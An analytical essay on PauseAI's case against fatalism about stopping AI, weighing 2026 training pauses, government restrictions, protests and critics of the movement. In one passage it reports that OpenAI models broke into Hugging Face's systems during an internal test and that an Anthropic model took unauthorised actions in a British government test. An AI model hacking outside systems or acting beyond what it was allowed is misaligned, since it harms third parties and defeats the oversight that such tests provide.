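The year's events are a better test of the claim that nobody can slow AI than anything available in 2023. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. So a government can act quickly against the leading companies when it wants to, though these measures limited the sale of models and not the training of new ones.

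In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Developers in an assurance game would say roughly this, though developers in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely ask for the same thing.

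Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, and an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during a British government test. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter for the pauses. But the incidents would have alarmed the companies even without the letter, so the pauses are weak evidence that a change in what people thought possible caused them.

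In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed within a day. Meindertsma had described one of them, Elon Musk, as racing because there was no pause button.

Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted this. The delay counts against the idea that competition prevents any company from slowing down. Amodei ordered it while calling a general pause infeasible, so fatalism about stopping AI needn't prevent a developer from slowing down a little.

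But Anthropic's delay probably made very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The company had postponed one large training run while the rest of its research continued. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median effect of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates aren't independent. These figures fit a weaker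 form of the inevitability claim, that one careful company can't do much by itself. PauseAI agrees, which is why it wants a treaty.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). PauseAI had paraphrased OpenAI's strategy as assuming that a pause is impossible, though people who propose limits presumably think their rivals might accept some. But Altman and Brockman aren't proposing to stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI also gives up nothing until somebody turns the proposal into a binding rule.

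Premise 3 is fairly plausible for a pause of several years that the United States and China both enforce, but much less plausible for a pause in only one country. Governments currently have the means to enforce a pause, and the companies have shown that they can stop some of their work. However, the United States and China do not both have the political will, and nobody has shown that campaigners can create it. No technical barrier rules out a joint pause.

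### Why PauseAI says to try anyway

PauseAI's fallback advice, that people should join even if they think a pause is improbable, doesn't depend on the prophecy argument. If a campaign raises the chance of a successful pause by one percentage point, and such a pause would be worth 100 units of good, the campaign is worth 1 unit on average, before subtracting its costs. This is true even if pessimism has no effect on the outcome and everyone's pessimism is accurate.

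Whether a campaign for a pause is worth running depends partly on how much harm it would do if it failed. Suppose it has a 1% chance of success, success would do 100 units of good, and running it uses 0.1 units' worth of resources. Then it is worth running only if failure would do less than about 0.9 units of harm on average. If failure did even 1 unit of harm, a hundredth of the good from success, trying would be a mistake. The lower the chance of success, the less harm it takes to make the campaign not worth running.

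PauseAI expects campaigning to do some good even if it never wins a pause, by informing people about the risks, bringing money and jobs into AI safety, and making more moderate proposals look reasonable. A campaign that never wins a pause also can't cause an overhang or hand the lead to a less careful country. Those dangers come from a bad pause, such as one that only the most careful companies obey or one that governments abandon after a year. An early pause that seemed pointless or expensive might also make people less willing to support a later one when they needed it more.

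So someone who accepts the fallback should care a good deal about which pause they campaign for. A treaty that takes effect only once both the United States and China have joined would avoid much of this harm, but it would be harder to get. Lifland's plan is riskier because the United States would stop first, but it limits the risk by letting the United States start again if China won't negotiate.

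## Protest as a remedy for fatalism, and its critics

PauseAI hopes to break fatalism by making worried people visible to each other and to politicians. In October 2023 the organisers of an international day of protest wrote in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* that "showing up is how we show the public our concern". They added that money and intellectual support couldn't replace attendance.

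### How a crowd could change minds

Da Rui and Fournes think many people worry about AI but keep quiet because they assume their view is unpopular. Each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, which could start a chain reaction called a preference cascade.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much such a chain can depend on one person. Suppose ten colleagues all worry about AI. The boldest will say so whatever the others do, the next will speak once one colleague has, the next once two have, and so on up to the most timid, who waits for the other nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second-boldest needs to hear two people instead of one, the boldest speaks and nobody follows, even though the group is almost exactly as worried and as brave as before. A protest could provide the second voice that this colleague needs to hear.

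PauseAI can reasonably hope for a cascade even when few people march. But this hope is hard to test, because people are quiet both before a cascade and when none is coming.

A cascade also corrects a belief about what *other people* think, while the inevitability claim is about whether anyone can stop AI. A crowd in London should change your mind if you think AI is unstoppable because nobody else cares enough to act, but not if you think so because China will build it anyway. And anyone who follows the polls has known since 2023 that most people want AI to slow down. Da Rui and Fournes partly answer this by citing research by the sociologist Damon Centola suggesting that people take a risky public stand only after repeated contact with others they trust, which a poll can't provide. They therefore want volunteers to recruit among their own friends and colleagues.

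Fournes compares a politician deciding whether to support a pause to someone choosing a restaurant to impress a date. A packed but unremarkable place is safer than an empty one they've heard is wonderful, because if the packed place disappoints, a whole crowd made the same mistake. A visible movement "fills the empty restaurant", so a politician who backs a pause no longer risks being wrong alone. The movement would help even if no politician were a fatalist, since the diner already suspects that the empty restaurant is better.

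The comparison also suggests how protest could go wrong. Twenty people outside an office might persuade passers-by that hardly anyone cares.

Da Rui and Fournes say representatives judge letters more by how many arrive and how much effort the senders made than by how well they are written. A voter who works out whom to write to and what to say will probably remember the issue at the next election. But PauseAI also gives supporters a tool called Activoice, which removes most of that effort by sending a personalised email in under a minute. Such an email is weaker evidence of commitment than marching through London on a Saturday.

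### From seven people to several hundred

PauseAI's protests were tiny at first. Seven people took part in Brussels in 2023, where Sam Altman was speaking. Two people came to the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office: its organiser, Alistair Stewart, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. The protests announced as the largest ever took place in seven locations in six countries; *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) gives the date as 21 October 2023. But Meindertsma said in his 2024 Clearer Thinking interview that PauseAI's largest protest so far had drawn about 20 people.

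In February 2024, just after OpenAI deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, Elmore helped organise a protest outside the company's San Francisco office. The protesters demanded that OpenAI stay out of military work and urged its engineers to stop building AGI. The appeal to engineers challenges the inevitability claim fairly directly, because it treats AGI as something that particular people choose to build. OpenAI had already defended the policy change, saying that its rules still forbade using its tools to develop weapons and that it wanted to allow projects such as cybersecurity work with the Pentagon. It did not restore the ban, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

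PauseAI UK had a little more success with Google DeepMind. Sixty policymakers signed the group's open letter to the company's head, Demis Hassabis. News coverage of the letter revealed that Google DeepMind had not let the British government's AI safety institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google might have done this anyway, and early testing is a far smaller demand than a pause.

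On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to a PauseAI press release (2026). The marchers demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. This demand makes sense in an assurance game, because each company that says it would stop gives the others more reason to expect that it would. In September the heads of several companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, but they were responding to Amodei, and there is no sign that the march influenced them.

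PauseAI UK marched again on 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts the turnout at hundreds, while *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, puts it at close to a thousand. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also reports around 1,000 and says PauseAI called the rally its largest to date. The higher figure may come from the organisers, so the safest description is "several hundred, perhaps a thousand".

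Other groups organised some of the year's best-known protests. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions founded the nonprofit Irreplaceable, which called the "Freeze AI Now" walkout of 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reports that hundreds gathered outside the BBC on 5 December. Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull the Plug organised that march.

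### Hope or alarm

The growth in protest doesn't show that fewer people are fatalists. PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street in mid-September after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in the preceding days, following such warnings and stories about AI agents hacking companies. Miller told Foot that "suddenly the message clicks."

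Miller is describing alarm, and his account fits the self-fulfilling prophecy argument less well than it fits Meindertsma and Barten's 2023 argument that people would support a pause once they grasped the danger.

The American government's temporary ban on Anthropic's best models in June gave people a reason for hope. If a lack of hope had been keeping people from joining, some should have joined then, but Miller says growth was fairly steady until September. This is only weak evidence, because many people may not have heard about the ban or taken it as a sign that anyone could stop AI.

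One volunteer's story supports PauseAI's account better. In a comment under da Rui and Fournes's essay, a software developer says he learned about AGI from podcasts in 2025. In January 2026 he came across a recorded talk from a PauseAI conference, which gave him hope and convinced him to do something. He went to the Brussels conference in February, where he first met people in person who shared his worry, then quit his job to volunteer full-time. He was already alarmed before he found hope and company. He isn't a typical member of the public, but about two hundred people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month, and the group could ask each of them whether they had thought a year earlier that anyone could stop AI.

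Most of September's new supporters evidently didn't march in November. If 20,000 people signed up, at most about one in twenty of them marched, since there were only a thousand or so marchers.

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI UK imagines its protests doubling in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations for a global pause. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, protests growing at that rate would reach about 700 by late November, which is consistent with the reports, but wouldn't reach a million until the end of 2032. A commenter points out that the AI Futures Project forecasts AI that outperforms top human experts around February 2029, when the march would have only about 10,600 people.

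Da Rui and Fournes are counting on a sudden surge of support after a shocking event rather than on steady growth. An organisation can use such a surge only if it has prepared for it. What happened in September looked a bit like this pattern.

### Whether somebody else could take the movement over

In a comment on the essay, TsviBT passed on an argument from a private group chat that a mass movement creates a "blob" of political will, which better-organised people in industry or politics then take over. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up in 1887 to regulate railways and which, on this account, fell under hostile control. An AI movement might similarly give the biggest AI companies a protected position, or leave China alone in the lead.

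Another commenter replied that this would count against any attempt at regulation, whether or not the public had demanded it, and that critics would have to show that the result was worse than unrestricted competition. TsviBT, who supports campaigning for a halt, answered that the danger could still differ in degree, because private diplomacy has some natural protection that a public movement lacks.

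PauseAI's representative accepted that co-option was a real threat and said the main defence was a demand so clear that people would notice any tampering. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch gave an example of members being watchful. When a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines covering catastrophic risk, a colleague with experience of climate campaigning warned within minutes that companies could use them for a sham, as they had with greenwashing.

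A clear demand helps because it is easier to check whether companies have stopped training larger models than whether they are being "responsible". But the word "pause" is easy to use loosely, and people have already applied it to Anthropic's postponement of one training run.

Drift is a more immediate problem. Another director of the Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much more about other AI risks or grievances than about extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Fournes telling the crowd at the February march that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Da Rui and Fournes go further, saying that at an assembly afterwards, people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord".

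If true, this would be good evidence that protest changes minds, but a commenter who was there disputes it. The commenter recalls tables of about eight people listing their concerns, and thinks nobody changed their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The commenter was also disappointed that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction.

PauseAI tries to keep its branches on message by making them sign a charter and licensing its name to them, which it can withdraw if they stray. It has no such control over its partners. Pull the Plug, which co-organised the February march with PauseAI UK, also organised the December one, where, Mills reports, campaigners demanded limits on data centres. Many people who watched both marches would probably see one movement against AI in general.

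### Sympathisers who stay away

In March 2025 somebody asked on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, why people who favour slowing AI don't endorse PauseAI. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives some reasons under da Rui and Fournes's essay. The commenter agrees that fatalism stops people from acting and that the race story is partly self-fulfilling, and thinks PauseAI is well worth funding, but has doubts about the remedy.

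The commenter suspects that people with contacts in the White House have much more influence than a mass movement, and points out that the government acted in June without any visible public campaign. PauseAI replied that politicians can act without public pressure, but that a lasting international pause requires it because such a pause goes against the interests of industry and governments. One official can also undo what another did overnight. This is a good reply with respect to a treaty, though PauseAI thereby concedes that not every useful restriction needs a movement.

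The CeSIA commenter also wonders whether PauseAI's reputation puts people off, since the Future of Life Institute got far more support for a similar statement. PauseAI attributes the difference to its smaller reach, noting that the institute spent $17 million in 2024. It adds that some prominent scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance to protect a middle-ground position. This is close to Fournes's restaurant problem, because well-known people stay away partly out of concern for what others would think if they joined.

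Another sympathiser hasn't donated because PauseAI itself doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build frontier AI. This person guesses that a treaty started by American policymakers is three times as likely to succeed as one started by Australian policymakers, but has no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers reply that countries outside the US-China rivalry could propose a treaty without either side appearing to give in.

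Elmore's public criticism of people who join AI companies has divided potential allies of PauseAI US. Dave Kasten, who works in AI policy, says Elmore has repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. Kasten considers such attacks unwarranted and personal, and says they make it hard for others to work with the group. Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, replies that people who announce a job at an AI company otherwise receive little but praise. Caleb Biddulph, who had been considering a donation, read Elmore's posts and thought having someone like that around was probably good on balance. It seemed useful to him to consider whether working with the companies made one complicit.

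Elmore's approach does address one kind of fatalism. An engineer who says somebody will build AGI anyway is using inevitability as an excuse, and public disapproval makes that excuse less comfortable. Disapproval could also make such jobs harder to fill, even if it persuades no one that a pause is possible. But more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed July's call for help in slowing down together. These are some of the people a pause campaign most needs, and they may be less willing to join one whose American leader condemns them for their jobs.

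### Whether PauseAI can afford to continue

In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI's money would run out in October. They needed $300,000 a year to keep the executive team going and about $1 million to expand as planned. In the comments, a PauseAI representative said that a new donation should keep the organisation going for about two more months, until roughly December. PauseAI doesn't seem to have announced since then whether it has raised more.

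If the money runs out, PauseAI plans to rely on volunteers again, as it did at the start. The Australian branch says it would carry on regardless. Volunteers could probably keep organising marches, but they would struggle to train many new members at once. Even before tens of thousands more people signed up in September, Da Rui and Fournes wrote that newcomers were arriving faster than PauseAI could take them in.
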